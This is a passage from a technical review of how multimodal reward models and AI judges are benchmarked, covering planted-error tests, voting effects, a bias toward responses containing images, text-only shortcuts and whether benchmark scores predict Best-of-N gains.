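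The large number of existence errors is also weak evidence that judges are unusually likely to miss them. These errors make up 59% of the tags, but more than 90% of the source pool came from collections about hallucination, where invented objects are a standard concern. Testing this would require tagging a random sample of the pool to see whether the share is lower there. The categories also overlap. Many of the mathematics problems rely heavily on a diagram, so a judge that misreads an angle makes a perceptual mistake that counts as a reasoning error.

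Li and colleagues also claim that increasing model size improves perception more than reasoning. The error rate on counting pairs fell from 74.1% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL to 55.9% with the 72-billion-parameter version, while the average reduction on reasoning pairs across model families was 6.0 points. However, the smaller Qwen2-VL was a filter model and the larger one was not, so some of the improvement would have appeared even if both counted equally well. There are also only 60 counting pairs, so the difference is about 11 pairs. The reasoning results vary widely, from a gain of 12.3 points between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to a loss of 1.3 points between the two Molmo models.

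Yasunaga and colleagues did not select examples based on judges' failures, and they found the opposite pattern. Most judges struggled with reasoning, in both mathematics and code, and with safety, especially detecting toxic content. But this result also depends on how they chose the questions. They kept mathematics questions only if a model got them right in some attempts and wrong in others, and they did not apply this rule to the short questions about what an image shows.

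The two benchmarks can't show whether perception or reasoning is the bigger problem. But Gemini-1.5-Pro made far more mistakes on the filtered pairs than its usual error rate would predict, which supports the narrower claim that strong judges miss false details in otherwise good descriptions and tend to miss them where small models do.

### Planting the error in a correct answer

A fairer test of perception adds a known error to a correct answer and checks whether the judge detects it. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from the MLLM-as-a-Judge collection. A generative model rewrites correct responses to include an error about something visible, such as a colour, a count or a position, but keeps the reasoning and the fluent wording. The judge fails if it scores the altered version as high as the original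 or higher.

Although the pairs in this test were not chosen based on any judge's failures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed on 30.5% of them. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a dedicated judge of the same size, failed on 23.5%.

Park and colleagues then asked each judge directly about the relevant visual fact. On 14.0% of all pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to rank the responses correctly and also got the direct question wrong, so it had apparently misread the image. On another 16.4%, it answered the question correctly but still didn't put the correct response ahead. The figures for Flex-Judge-VL-7B were 9.4% and 14.1%. More than half of each judge's ranking errors were therefore on pairs where it answered the direct question correctly.

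Park and colleagues infer that judges anchor on the text of a plausible response and neglect their own perception. Another explanation is that the direct question directs the model to the suspicious detail, while a judge with two long responses has to find it. Lucky guesses on the direct questions would also inflate the share of errors that seem unrelated to visual perception.

Park and colleagues' second experiment is less conclusive. When the altered response had faulty reasoning as well as a visual error, judges preferred the correct response more than 80% of the time. When it had only the visual error, their accuracy fell by over 10 points. The researchers take this as a sign that judges rely on flaws in the reasoning and have little visual grounding.

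But two flaws are easier to catch than one, whatever their kind. Suppose a judge notices any given flaw 60% of the time and guesses when it notices none. With one flaw, the judge is right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. With two, it notices at least one 84% of the time, so it is right 92% of the time. Accuracy differs by 12 points even though both flaws are equally easy to notice. A version with faulty reasoning and no visual error would distinguish between the two explanations.

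Park and colleagues also trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B on responses with planted errors, which cut its failure rate on the controlled test from 23.5% to 14.3%. The training data and the test used the same kind of alteration, so a large gain is unsurprising. On ordinary comparisons in MLLM-as-a-Judge, without ties, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.1% with training on general preference pairs, and to 64.4% with training on the planted errors instead. Either mistakes in perception cause few of the errors on ordinary pairs, or this training does little to prevent them.

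Both judges in the failure analysis are small. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on four much stronger judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions about images and then altered its answers in 18 ways. Human annotators kept an alteration if it clearly deserved a lower score but wasn't too obvious, which left 1,253 pairs with text responses.

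When the judges compared the two answers, they failed to choose the original in 11.6% to 22.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, though it had also written the answers. When the judges scored one answer at a time, they gave 24.6% to 47.6% of the altered answers the same score as the originals.

Part of the advantage of comparing may be luck. The annotators had set aside some harmless alterations, such as paraphrases, for which the right verdict is a tie. When comparing, the judges called a tie in only 12% to 22.5% of these cases, so they usually pick a winner even when there is none. A judge that overlooks an error and picks at random is right half the time, so a failure rate of 13% could mean that it overlooked the error in about 26% of the pairs.

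Khan and colleagues also sorted the alterations by type, which provides the best available evidence for the claim about perception. When judges saw one answer at a time, they missed errors of visual grounding (a wrong object, colour or position) and semantic interpretation (such as "sari" in place of "kimono") more often than errors of visual reasoning. The gap shrank when judges compared two answers.

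The sorting is imperfect, though. Of the 500 alterations under visual grounding, 131 only make the answer vaguer, such as by replacing "Tesla" with "vehicle" or leaving out a detail. A judge that doesn't penalise these may perceive the image correctly but tolerate vague answers. The visual reasoning category includes reporting five dogs where there are three, which is a perceptual error by most definitions.

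When a judge fails to penalize a planted error, its explanation usually doesn't mention the error either. Khan and colleagues had another model search their Gemini judge's explanations for errors the judge had noticed but not penalized. It found some, mostly when the judge scored single answers, but counting them improved detection only slightly. Together with Park and colleagues' results from asking direct questions, this suggests that judges can often see a detail but don't check it unprompted. The evidence comes from different models, so the connection is tentative.

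If checking is the problem, training a model to judge should help even without better vision. Li and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained on examples of judging. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose by 14.7 points, to 52.9%, for the version that scores each response separately, and by 9.2 points, to 47.4%, for the version that compares them. But the original model is a close relative of a filter model and started at about 38%, so any training that changed its verdicts would have moved it toward 50%.

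### More votes, same mistakes

Taking the majority of several verdicts strengthens whichever way a judge already leans on a pair. If it is right with probability p, and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

At p = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 68%. At p = 0.4, the sum is 32%.

In Li and colleagues' results on VL-RewardBench, a judge's score relative to chance (50%) tracks the effect of extra votes better than its size does. GPT-4o, which scores above 50%, gained 2.4 points from extra votes. GPT-4o-mini, somewhat below 50%, stayed level, and Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B, slightly lower still, lost 1.7 and 2.6 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit from voting and smaller ones may suffer, but the two models that lost most are among the largest open ones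 they tested.

Inconsistent verdicts on a small share of the pairs would be enough to produce a loss of 1.7 points. If Qwen2-VL-72B had a 40% chance of being right on a fifth of the pairs and always gave the same verdict on the rest, taking five votes would lower its score by about that amount.

However, the gains and losses from voting may be mostly noise. Li and colleagues' sampling settings leave so little randomness that a repeated verdict should seldom change unless the order of the responses does. When a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, a majority vote over five random orders is right half the time, the same as a single vote. Voting would then have no systematic effect. The gains and losses are also not much larger than the 1.45-point standard deviation in GPT-4o-mini's score across different sampling settings.

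Reporting the voting results by category would help decide between these explanations. If voting reinforces the answers a judge already tends to give, it should raise Qwen2-VL-72B's score on the reasoning pairs, currently 58%, and lower its score on the hallucination pairs, currently 33%. If the changes are noise, they should not follow this pattern.

Voting did not make any of the judges tested noticeably worse on Multimodal RewardBench 2, where they score above chance. Hu and colleagues took up to nine votes on 300 pairs from each task. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 0.8 to 1.2 points, and the Qwen3-VL models gained nothing measurable. One would expect this if the losses on VL-RewardBench came from pairs selected against the judges, though noise could also explain it.

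Taking nine votes instead of one raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 71.3% to 72.5%. If its verdicts had been independent and had a 71.3% chance of being right on every pair, a majority vote of nine would have been right about 92% of the time. The model evidently keeps making the same mistakes, which more votes can't correct.

More reasoning doesn't reliably correct these weaknesses either. Khan and colleagues varied how much their judges could reason before giving a verdict. More reasoning helped judges score single text answers but generally made them worse at comparisons, where low or medium settings did best. The researchers could not see the models' reasoning and do not settle on a cause.

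### A preference for responses that contain images

In 297 reasoning pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, one response includes images that the model made as it worked and the other is text only. An unbiased judge should be about equally accurate whether the better response is the one with images or the one without. The table pools Hu and colleagues' results for these pairs, weighted by the number of pairs of each type.

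| Judge | Accuracy when the image response is better (144 pairs) | Accuracy when the text response is better (153 pairs) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 12.4% | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 18.3% | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 88.2% | 38.9% | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.5% | 30.5% | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 77.1% | 41.1% | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 52.9% | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 70.3% | 16 |
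| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.1% | 42.7% | 0 |

Hu and colleagues highlight gaps of 27.7 to 49.3 points, but their full results contain much larger ones. Assuming GPT-4.1 never declared a tie, it chose the image response in 85% of the pairs where that was the right choice and 88% of the pairs where it was the wrong one, so its verdicts on these pairs were almost unrelated to quality.

Hu and colleagues report a gap of 17.9 points for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure covers only the pairs in which the rejected response has flawed reasoning. Pooling all the pairs, as they did for GPT-5, gives 16.1. They also write that all judges share the bias, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows none. It is still a poor judge, since it scored below chance either way.

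The bias is strong enough to make a judge choose a wrong answer. In 100 of the pairs, the text response is correct and the image response reaches the wrong answer. GPT-5 chose the correct response in 40% of its verdicts on these pairs, compared with 79% when both responses were text only. Some of the reasoning task's apparent difficulty therefore comes from this preference rather than from reasoning.

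The reasoning task had no disagreement filter, so selection does not explain the gaps. Sampling error does not explain them either, since even Gemini 3 Pro's gap is well outside its margin of error of about 9 points.

It is less certain exactly what the judges prefer. Two of the systems that wrote responses were agents built on o3 and GPT-5 that sketch while they reason, and many of the responses with images probably came from them. Judges might favour these agents' writing style, or the appearance of thorough work, rather than the images themselves. Running the judges again with the images removed or replaced by irrelevant ones would show whether the images matter.

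In this benchmark, the text response is better slightly more often than the response with images, so preferring images is not a sensible rule of thumb here. A chat model trained on verdicts with this preference could learn to add drawings whether or not they help.

### Two outputs from one model

Hu and colleagues compared judges' accuracy on pairs from the same model with their accuracy on pairs from different models. The table shows results for the two highest-scoring judges.

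| Task | Gemini 3 Pro, same model | Gemini 3 Pro, different models | GPT-5, same model | GPT-5, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 70.4% | 79.7% | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Image editing | 71.0% | 79.3% | 71.7% | 76.2% |
| Interleaved | 72.8% | 82.0% | 69.4% | 82.1% |
| Reasoning | 78.7% | 79.8% | 68.4% | 70.8% |

On the three generation tasks, the leading judges all did worse when comparing two outputs from the same model than when comparing outputs from different models, by about 5 to 13 points. Hu and colleagues explain that outputs from the same model differ only in fine details, while outputs from different models differ in general quality. The difference is small on the reasoning task, where most pairs can be judged against a known answer.

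When two images come from different models, a judge may also take a shortcut by recognising each model's style and choosing the model people usually prefer. People preferred the output of GPT-Image-1 in 60.4% of its text-to-image comparisons and that of FLUX, an open model, in 36.8%. If each rate is treated as a win rate against an average opponent, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that GPT-Image-1 beats FLUX about 72% of the time. A judge could therefore reach about 72% accuracy on such pairs without reading the prompt. The shortcut would give only 53% on pairs from GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4, which people rated almost as highly, and it cannot work when both images come from the same model.

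Noisier labels on same-model pairs could account for part of the gap, since people presumably also find similar outputs harder to rank. If 8% of the labels were wrong on same-model pairs and 3% on different-model pairs, a judge with a true accuracy of 80% on both would score 75.2% and 78.2%. That 3-point difference is a third of Gemini 3 Pro's gap on text-to-image pairs. Disagreement filtering, however, may have narrowed the gap, because it probably removed more pairs with an obvious winner from the different-model group.

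Some pairs of similar outputs are harder to judge than others. In image editing, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 84.6% of the pairs that involved a lot of text, such as product posters, but only 68.5% of those that combined several input images. A misspelt word is easy to identify, but checking whether an edit has kept the right features of two or three source images takes several comparisons at once.

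Khan and colleagues got similar results with planted errors. They had Gemini 3 Pro Image generate a picture and then edit a mistake into it, so the two versions were nearly identical. With the simplest prompt, the four judges failed to choose the original in 31.5% to 36.1% of comparisons, about twice their failure rate on text. The judges did worst on violations of physics or common sense, such as a shadow that points toward the light, and best on clashing styles or unfinished scenes.

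Asking the judges to compare the images on several named aspects lowered the failure rate to between 17.7% and 25.9%. That fits the idea that judges overlook details because they don't know where to look. But Khan and colleagues counted only the aspects relevant to the planted error, which made it easier for the judges to succeed. A reward model has to decide which aspect matters without being told where the mistake is.

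### What the older datasets could have shown

The older collections already contained the details that judges missed. But the 932 filtered pairs make up less than 1% of the source pool, so a judge could get them all wrong and still score 99% overall. Selecting examples that judges got wrong gathered these pairs in one place. Park and colleagues exposed the same weakness differently, by editing responses in MLLM-as-a-Judge, one of the older collections.

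Researchers could also have found on ordinary pairs that voting helps little, but they would have been less likely to see it do harm, because even small judges score around 60% or more on random pairs.

POVID already offered fine distinctions by pairing correct descriptions with slightly altered copies. The two descriptions in each pair are at least as similar as two responses from one model. POVID had nothing comparable for generated images, and earlier collections of preferences between images covered weaker generators. ImageReward, a reward model trained on such preferences, scores 54.0% on the text-to-image pairs of Hu and colleagues, who suggest that its training data no longer resemble the output of current generators.

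The six older collections could not expose the preference for responses with images. They contain only text responses, so judges never had to choose between a wrong answer with a drawing and a right answer without one.

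## Can a judge pick the right answer without using the image?

Judges often miss a false detail that they can catch when asked about it directly. They may not always check the image before giving a verdict, so they may sometimes pick the right answer without it. The wording of the two responses can contain shortcuts, which are cues such as length, style or implausible claims that can predict which response is labeled better without using the image.

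Yasunaga and colleagues print example pairs from Multimodal RewardBench, some of which are easier than others to judge from the text alone. One question asks in how many directions a car stopped at a traffic light can go. The preferred response says three, lists them and describes the sign with the arrows, while the rejected response says two in one short sentence. A judge that favours long, specific answers gets this pair right without using the image. Another question asks for the name of a place and offers four US states, but the responses are just "C" and "D", so a judge without the image can only guess.

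A rejected response can also sound implausible. If one description of a bathroom mentions a toothbrush and the other mentions a canoe, most people would reject the one with the canoe without looking at the image, and they would usually be right.

A judge can sometimes reach a sound verdict from the text alone. For example, it doesn't need the diagram to reject a solution that adds 17 and 26 and gets 33. Textual shortcuts do harm when they hold in one dataset and fail in another, because a reward model that relies on them then ranks the wrong responses higher.

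### Reward models trained without images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how accurate a reward model can be without images. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who built VL-RewardBench.) Starting from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, they trained scalar reward models separately on VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, which are all also sources of VL-RewardBench. No image appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

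They then removed the images from the training pairs, the test pairs or both. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model got right when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
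| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing images from both training and testing lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average, so the text of these datasets nearly determines the label. Removing them only from testing lowered scores by 2.8 points, so models trained with images had still learned the text cues.

Accuracy was much lower when the test pairs came from a different dataset. The next table covers the ordinary models, which had images throughout.

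| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy fell from 91.4% within a dataset to 68.1% across datasets. The model trained on POVID scored perfectly on POVID but slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The amount of training data made little difference. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on all 79,000.

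The drop could also come from a difference in labelling standards. Li, Wen and colleagues assume that the preferences in all three datasets reflect the same standard, that responses should be faithful and helpful. But GPT-4V labelled VLFeedback, while people corrected the responses in RLHF-V. If GPT-4V gives more weight to helpfulness than those people did, a model that learned its preferences perfectly would lose accuracy on RLHF-V even without shortcuts.

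### How much do the models rely on text?

To separate the two causes, Li, Wen and colleagues used a text-only reward model to split each test set from another dataset in two. One part contains the pairs that the text-only model gets right, and the other contains the pairs it gets wrong. They then ran the ordinary model, with images, on both parts. The difference in its accuracy is their measure of reliance on text, called Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD):

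$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model right}) - \text{Acc}(\text{text-only model wrong}).$$

A model that scores 85% on the first part and 45% on the second has an SFD of 40 points. Across the six combinations of training and test data, the SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

Part of any such gap comes from difficulty, because pairs that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, with no other connection between their errors. The SFD would be about 15 points, even though neither model depends on the other's cues. Difficulty could therefore explain the smallest value, but hardly the average. A useful control would be to split the pairs by whether a second ordinary model, trained separately with images, gets them right, and then measure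 the gap again.

Length is the most obvious text cue. The preferred response is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. A model that learned from POVID to judge only by length, favouring shorter responses, would be right on about a third of RLHF-V pairs. This may be one reason the POVID model did so badly on RLHF-V.

But response length explains little of the accuracy within a dataset. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced each test set so that the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy.

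POVID contains a more specific cue. The invented content in its rejected responses often describes things the question did not ask about, so a model can learn to reject irrelevant descriptions without checking whether they are true. When the two responses in one such pair were slightly reworded, neither the text-only model nor the ordinary one scored the correct response higher.

### Giving more weight to pairs that the text does not settle

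Li, Wen and colleagues argue that nobody can clean such cues out of a dataset by hand, because many are invisible to people. Their remedy changes the training instead. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. For each pair, they compare the loss of the copy with images, L, with that of the text-only copy, L_t, and compute a weight:

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}.$$

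They multiply the loss of the copy with images by this weight. Suppose the copy with images gives both responses in a pair the same score, so its loss is 0.69. If the text-only copy puts the preferred response two points ahead, its loss is 0.13 and the weight is about 0.15. If it puts the preferred response two points behind, its loss is 2.13 and the weight is about 0.75. The second case counts about five times as much, so training pushes the model harder to learn what it can't get from the text. After training, the researchers discard the text-only copy, and the remaining model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

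Average accuracy on other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and the SFD fell in all six combinations. Accuracy within a dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%, as expected when a model stops using some cues that work there. The small drop also suggests that putting extra weight on pairs where a shortcut fails did not teach the model to do the opposite of the shortcut, which would have reduced accuracy on the original data much more. Smaller models gained less on other datasets, 6.4 points with two billion parameters and 6.8 with four billion.

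The remedy also improved Best-of-N selection from 64 InternVL2-8B responses per prompt. On MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score from 43.4 to 39.9, while the reweighted model raised it to 44.5. The reweighted models did better in all nine combinations of training data and test, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o scored the responses, so any shortcuts it takes could have affected the results.

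### A safety category that may measure length

A shortcut can also determine the score on a whole benchmark category. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes reward models with a small scoring head on top of a frozen vision-language model. The head learns to score a web caption higher than an altered copy, which might change a red fence to a blue one. On the bias part of Multimodal RewardBench's safety category, the two-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the eight-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%.

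The smaller model scored five times as high on social bias, but the paper attributes the gap to response length. In a related set of training runs, the correlation between score and length was −0.57 for the smaller model, which gave shorter responses higher scores, and +0.44 for the larger one.

If the preferred response is the shorter one in a fraction q of a category's pairs, a judge that always picks the shorter response scores q, and one that always picks the longer response scores 1 − q. When q is near one half, neither strategy gives an advantage. When q is near one, the category mostly ranks judges by how often they pick the shorter response, regardless of what it is meant to measure.

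Length may not be the whole explanation. The preferred answer to every question in this category is that the matter is unclear, so a model that always scored the word "unclear" higher would get every pair right. If most of the rejected answers are longer, its scores would also correlate negatively with length, even if length played no part in them. A preference for short answers might help where the rejected answer names an occupation, but it would not help with the pair that Yasunaga and colleagues print, "Unclear." and "Poor.", where the preferred answer has the same number of words and more letters.

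Rewriting the preferred answer as "The photograph does not show whether this person is rich or poor" would help tell the two explanations apart. A head that gives higher scores to short answers should now reject it, and a head that gives higher scores to answers containing the word "unclear" should lose its advantage.

A judge shouldn't need the image for these pairs, because the point is that a face doesn't reveal wealth. But a judge that always prefers the response that declines to answer would score as well as one that has learned this. Adding questions that the photograph does answer, such as whether the person wears a hat, with "unclear" as the rejected response, would lower the score of a judge that always prefers declining to 50%.

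The category contains 508 of the 4,711 public pairs, enough to reverse the order of the two models. The smaller model leads 70.8% to 65.9% overall, but the larger one leads 65.8% to 60.2% on the five categories that *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* uses for comparison, which leave out bias and short visual questions.

### Why matching lengths does not remove the habit

Two thirds of the altered captions had exactly the same length as the originals, so it may seem odd that the heads learned anything about length. A simple formula shows why equal lengths don't prevent it. Suppose a head scores a response as af + bl, where f measures how well the facts fit the image, l is the length, and a and b are weights that training sets. The difference between two responses is

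$$r(y_w) - r(y_l) = a(f_w - f_l) + b(l_w - l_l).$$

When two captions are the same length, the second term is zero for any value of b. The loss then doesn't depend on how much weight the head gives to length, so training on such pairs doesn't push b toward zero. The heads also compared every original caption in a batch of eight with every altered one, so seven in eight comparisons were between captions of different images, and those captions usually differ in length.

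The responses in VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs have nearly equal lengths, so a preference for long answers barely raises a judge's score on them. For the same reason, those pairs can't show whether a judge has that preference.

Style can mislead a reward model even more than length can. In another run, a head trained to prefer human-written captions to model-written captions of the same images scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. The head had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both responses.

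### What a length difference centred on zero rules out

Li and colleagues subtracted the word count of the rejected response from that of the preferred one for every pair in VL-RewardBench. The differences form a bell shape around zero, and the researchers conclude that length does not bias the labels.

If POVID and RLHF-V pairs were mixed in equal numbers, the preferred response would be the longer one in 49.7% of cases, based on the proportions that Li, Wen and colleagues found. A judge that chose the shorter response on POVID pairs and the longer one on RLHF-V pairs would still be right about 68% of the time. It could tell the two collections apart by their writing style.

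The filtered pairs may not have the same proportions as the full collections, so this does not show that VL-RewardBench has such a pattern. Repeating the length check separately for each source would show whether it does.

A length check also can't detect other cues in the text. An invented brand name, a confident tone or an irrelevant aside may predict the label even when both responses are the same length.

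Some reward models were trained on data from VL-RewardBench's sources, so they could have learned the cues in those sources. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, 326 of VL-RewardBench's pairs also appear in the RLAIF-V training data. Models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen the data, but did no better on the rest. They may have remembered the pairs, or they may have learned shortcuts that hold throughout RLAIF-V. If they learned shortcuts, models could still learn them after the shared pairs were removed from the training data.

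### Selection can turn a shortcut around

Selecting examples that the filter models get wrong puts judges that share those models' habits at a disadvantage. A judge with the opposite habit would therefore gain points without looking at the image.

Suppose again that the more detailed response is better in two thirds of the source pool, but that the filter models only tend to prefer it. Each model is wrong on 30% of the pairs where the more detailed response is better and on 40% of the others, so it is right on two thirds of all pairs, about as often as Qwen2-VL-7B on random pairs. If the models' errors are otherwise independent, all four are wrong on 0.81% of the pairs where the more detailed response is better and on 2.56% of the others. The less detailed response is therefore better in 61% of the selected pairs, up from 33% in the pool.

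If the habit is stronger, with error rates of 20% and 60%, overall accuracy stays the same, but the less detailed response is better in 98% of the selected pairs. A judge that always chose the less detailed response would score 98% on the benchmark but be wrong on two thirds of ordinary comparisons.

This argument is based on how the selection works. Testing it directly would require judges' accuracy on the filtered pairs without images. The human check would remove some reversed pairs, since it discarded correct responses that differ only in style, but it would keep those in which the extra detail is false.

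Length does not seem to determine accuracy on the hallucination pairs, since the two scoring heads with opposite tendencies on length scored almost the same there, 76.2% and 76.5%. Both beat GPT-4o's 67.6%, although the smaller head has only 2,048 trained parameters. The heads may detect false details better, or they may have learned to rely on some other feature of the text that the filter models don't use.

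*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) includes a VL-RewardBench pair that could reward a judge for ignoring the image. The question asks how many tracks are visible in the snow. One response says many and the other says one. The second is labeled as better, but according to the paper the image clearly shows several tracks. If so, the filter models that contradicted the label were right, and the human check missed the mistake. The plural "tracks" also suggests "many", so a judge loses this point whether it uses the image or relies on the question's wording. We can't tell from one pair how common the problem is.

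Disagreement filtering, used in Multimodal RewardBench 2, should have a milder effect of the same kind. Judges tend to agree when a popular shortcut and the visible evidence favour the same response, so the filter drops those pairs and keeps more of the pairs where the two conflict, since judges are more likely to split on them. The shortcut becomes less reliable on the remaining pairs, but it can still be right on some of them because the filter doesn't check the judges' choices against the label.

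### Removing or swapping the image

The main results for VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench come from judges that received the images, so they can't show how many pairs judges can get right from the text alone. The simplest way to find out is to run the same judges again without the images. For the 1,250 pairs of VL-RewardBench, this requires little more than an ordinary evaluation.

The comparison has to allow for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses a measure called blind retention for models that answer questions about images:

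$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c},$$

where a_image and a_blind are the accuracies with and without the image and c is the accuracy of guessing. For a judge that chooses between two responses, c is 50%. If it scores 65% with images and 60% without, it keeps 92% of its raw accuracy but only two thirds of its advantage over a coin.

The correction can change the conclusion. Without images, a model with three billion parameters kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, so the two question sets seemed to depend on images about equally. After the correction, it kept 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse. The MathVerse result may not carry over to VL-RewardBench, which takes some of its reasoning questions from MathVerse. VL-RewardBench uses only versions that rely heavily on the diagram, where a model without the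 image should do worse, and it asks models to judge two answers rather than answer the question themselves.

Results on pairs chosen because judges got them wrong need more careful interpretation. The formula requires accuracy above chance with the image, which excludes many of the judges in the first VL-RewardBench results. A score far below 50% without the image would show that the judge is following a misleading cue in the text, not that the image is necessary.

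Testing a judge without the image also shows only the cues that judge already uses. To find which cues the benchmark contains, researchers could train a small text-only model on some of the pairs and test it on the rest, as Li, Wen and colleagues did with larger datasets. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* includes a more targeted prompt, in which the judge must pick the more informative response, correct or not, without the image. If a judge's ordinary verdicts usually match its answers to this prompt, even where the more informative response is wrong, the judge probably favours information over accuracy.

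Some judges may refuse to answer or behave oddly when the image is missing. Swapping in the image from another pair avoids this, and a judge that relies on the image should then change many of its verdicts. But a random image may fit neither response, and then there is no right answer.

A better swap uses an image that makes the rejected response correct. If one response says five cows are eating and the other says six, the benchmark would show the pair once with a photograph of five cows eating and once with a photograph of six. A judge that ignores the image and gives the same verdict both times is right exactly once, so no text shortcut can raise its score above 50%. Finding or making the second photograph takes work but is feasible for counts, colours and missing objects, which are among the errors VL-RewardBench already tags.

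## Does a higher benchmark score mean a more useful reward model?

Developers use reward models to choose among a model's answers or to train the model, so a benchmark score helps them only if it predicts how well a reward model will do those jobs. The easiest way to check is Best-of-N, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers and researchers score its picks. Experiments with both main benchmarks found that judges with higher scores also picked better answers, but a study from October 2026 found that this did not hold for some reward models.

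A Best-of-N result needs to be compared with a random pick and with a perfect selector, or oracle, which is right whenever at least one of the N answers is. If a model's answers are right 40% of the time on average, and at least one of its eight answers is right on 80% of questions, a random pick scores 40% and an oracle scores 80%. A reward model whose picks are right 50% of the time has therefore gained 10 of the 40 points available. For questions with short answers, another useful comparison is majority vote, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model.

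### Six judges on MMMU-Pro

Li and colleagues ran this test with two small models, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, and six judges compared the answers in pairs to choose one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

Across the six judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 with the gains for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.914 with those for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmark predicts how useful a judge will be.

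Six judges are few, however. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r measured on n judges:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For r = 0.914 and n = 6, z is 1.551 and its standard error is 0.577. The 95% interval for z is 1.551 ± 1.96 × 0.577, or 0.420 to 2.683, which converts back to correlations of 0.40 to 0.99. The same calculation for 0.946 gives 0.58 to 0.99. A complete lack of relationship is therefore unlikely, but the true correlation could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect. The second generating model adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same six judges chose among answers to the same questions.

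The benchmark and the test also overlap, because some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro. The reasoning category makes up a quarter of the benchmark and a third of its macro average. A judge that knows the academic content of MMMU-Pro therefore scores higher on the benchmark and also produces larger gains on the test. Li and colleagues could remove the overlap without new experiments by correlating the gains with accuracy on the general and hallucination pairs alone.

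General ability could also produce the correlation. A judge that can solve an MMMU-Pro question can choose the answer that matches its own, and the same ability probably helps it on VL-RewardBench. If general ability correlated at 0.96 with each measure, the two measures would correlate at about 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92 with each other, even with no other connection between them.

VL-RewardBench can still help developers choose a judge, since a stronger general model would still be the better choice. But it's unclear whether the benchmark predicts more than an ordinary test of the same models would. The practical value of GPT-4o's 17-point gain is also unclear, because if GPT-4o answers about 52% of these questions correctly on its own, a developer could use its answers and skip the selection.

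### Seven judges on four tasks

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment for each task in Multimodal RewardBench 2, using GenAI-Bench for image generation, GEdit-Bench for image editing, ISG-Bench for interleaved text and images, and EMMA for reasoning. For each task, a stronger and a weaker model produced eight candidates per prompt, and seven judges selected among them. Selection by GPT-5 raised the image generator FLUX from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench and GPT-4o from 32% to 45% on EMMA. Every correlation between the judges' accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the scores of the candidates they selected was above 0.8.

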